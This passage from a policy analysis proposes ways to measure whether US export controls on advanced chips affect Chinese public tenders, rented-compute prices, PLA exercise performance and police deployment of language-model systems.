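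A better study would compare tenders from before and after each change in US policy on chip sales. The US government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, said in July that it would grant such licences, began issuing them in August, and started reviewing H200 sales case by case in January 2026. For each tender, researchers would record the chip requested, the price, how long the buyer took to award a contract, and whether the buyer had to cancel and try again.

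They would also need tenders that the controls should not affect, for comparison. Tenders for police cameras are a good choice, because Hikvision reportedly buys its camera chips from a Chinese company. If tenders for Nvidia servers start to fail more often while camera tenders do not, the controls are a likely cause. If both fail more often, the buyers may have run out of money.

If the share of tenders that fail rose from 20% to 30% after a change in the rules, such a study would need about 290 tenders from before the change and 290 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. McFaul and Bresnick have found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, so the study might be just possible for one large rule change, but not for several small ones.

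The November 2026 rule on rented chips offers another test, because Chinese universities publish what they pay for rented compute. One recent notice found by Baptista offered H800s at 10 yuan (about $1.40) per chip-hour. If the rule works, such prices should rise during 2027 relative to those for Huawei's chips. Some of the rented servers may already be in China, where the rule affects them only indirectly, by sending more customers to the same suppliers.

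Prices and failed tenders would show whether the controls make computing harder to get, but not whether they weaken the PLA. To find that out, researchers would need to compare exercise results, such as the time between detecting a moving ship and ordering a simulated strike, for units that got a new system early and similar units that got it late. The PLA may have these records, but outsiders don't. Foreign crews watching Chinese exercises could time some of the visible steps, but they would also need to know which software each ship carried.

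To test whether chip limits affect the police, researchers could compare cities that delayed a language-model system because they could not get the chips with cities that installed one on time. They would have to leave out cities that delayed for lack of money, because those may also have fewer officers. They would also need to know how many people the police in each city questioned or detained over private messages, but Chinese police do not publish those figures.
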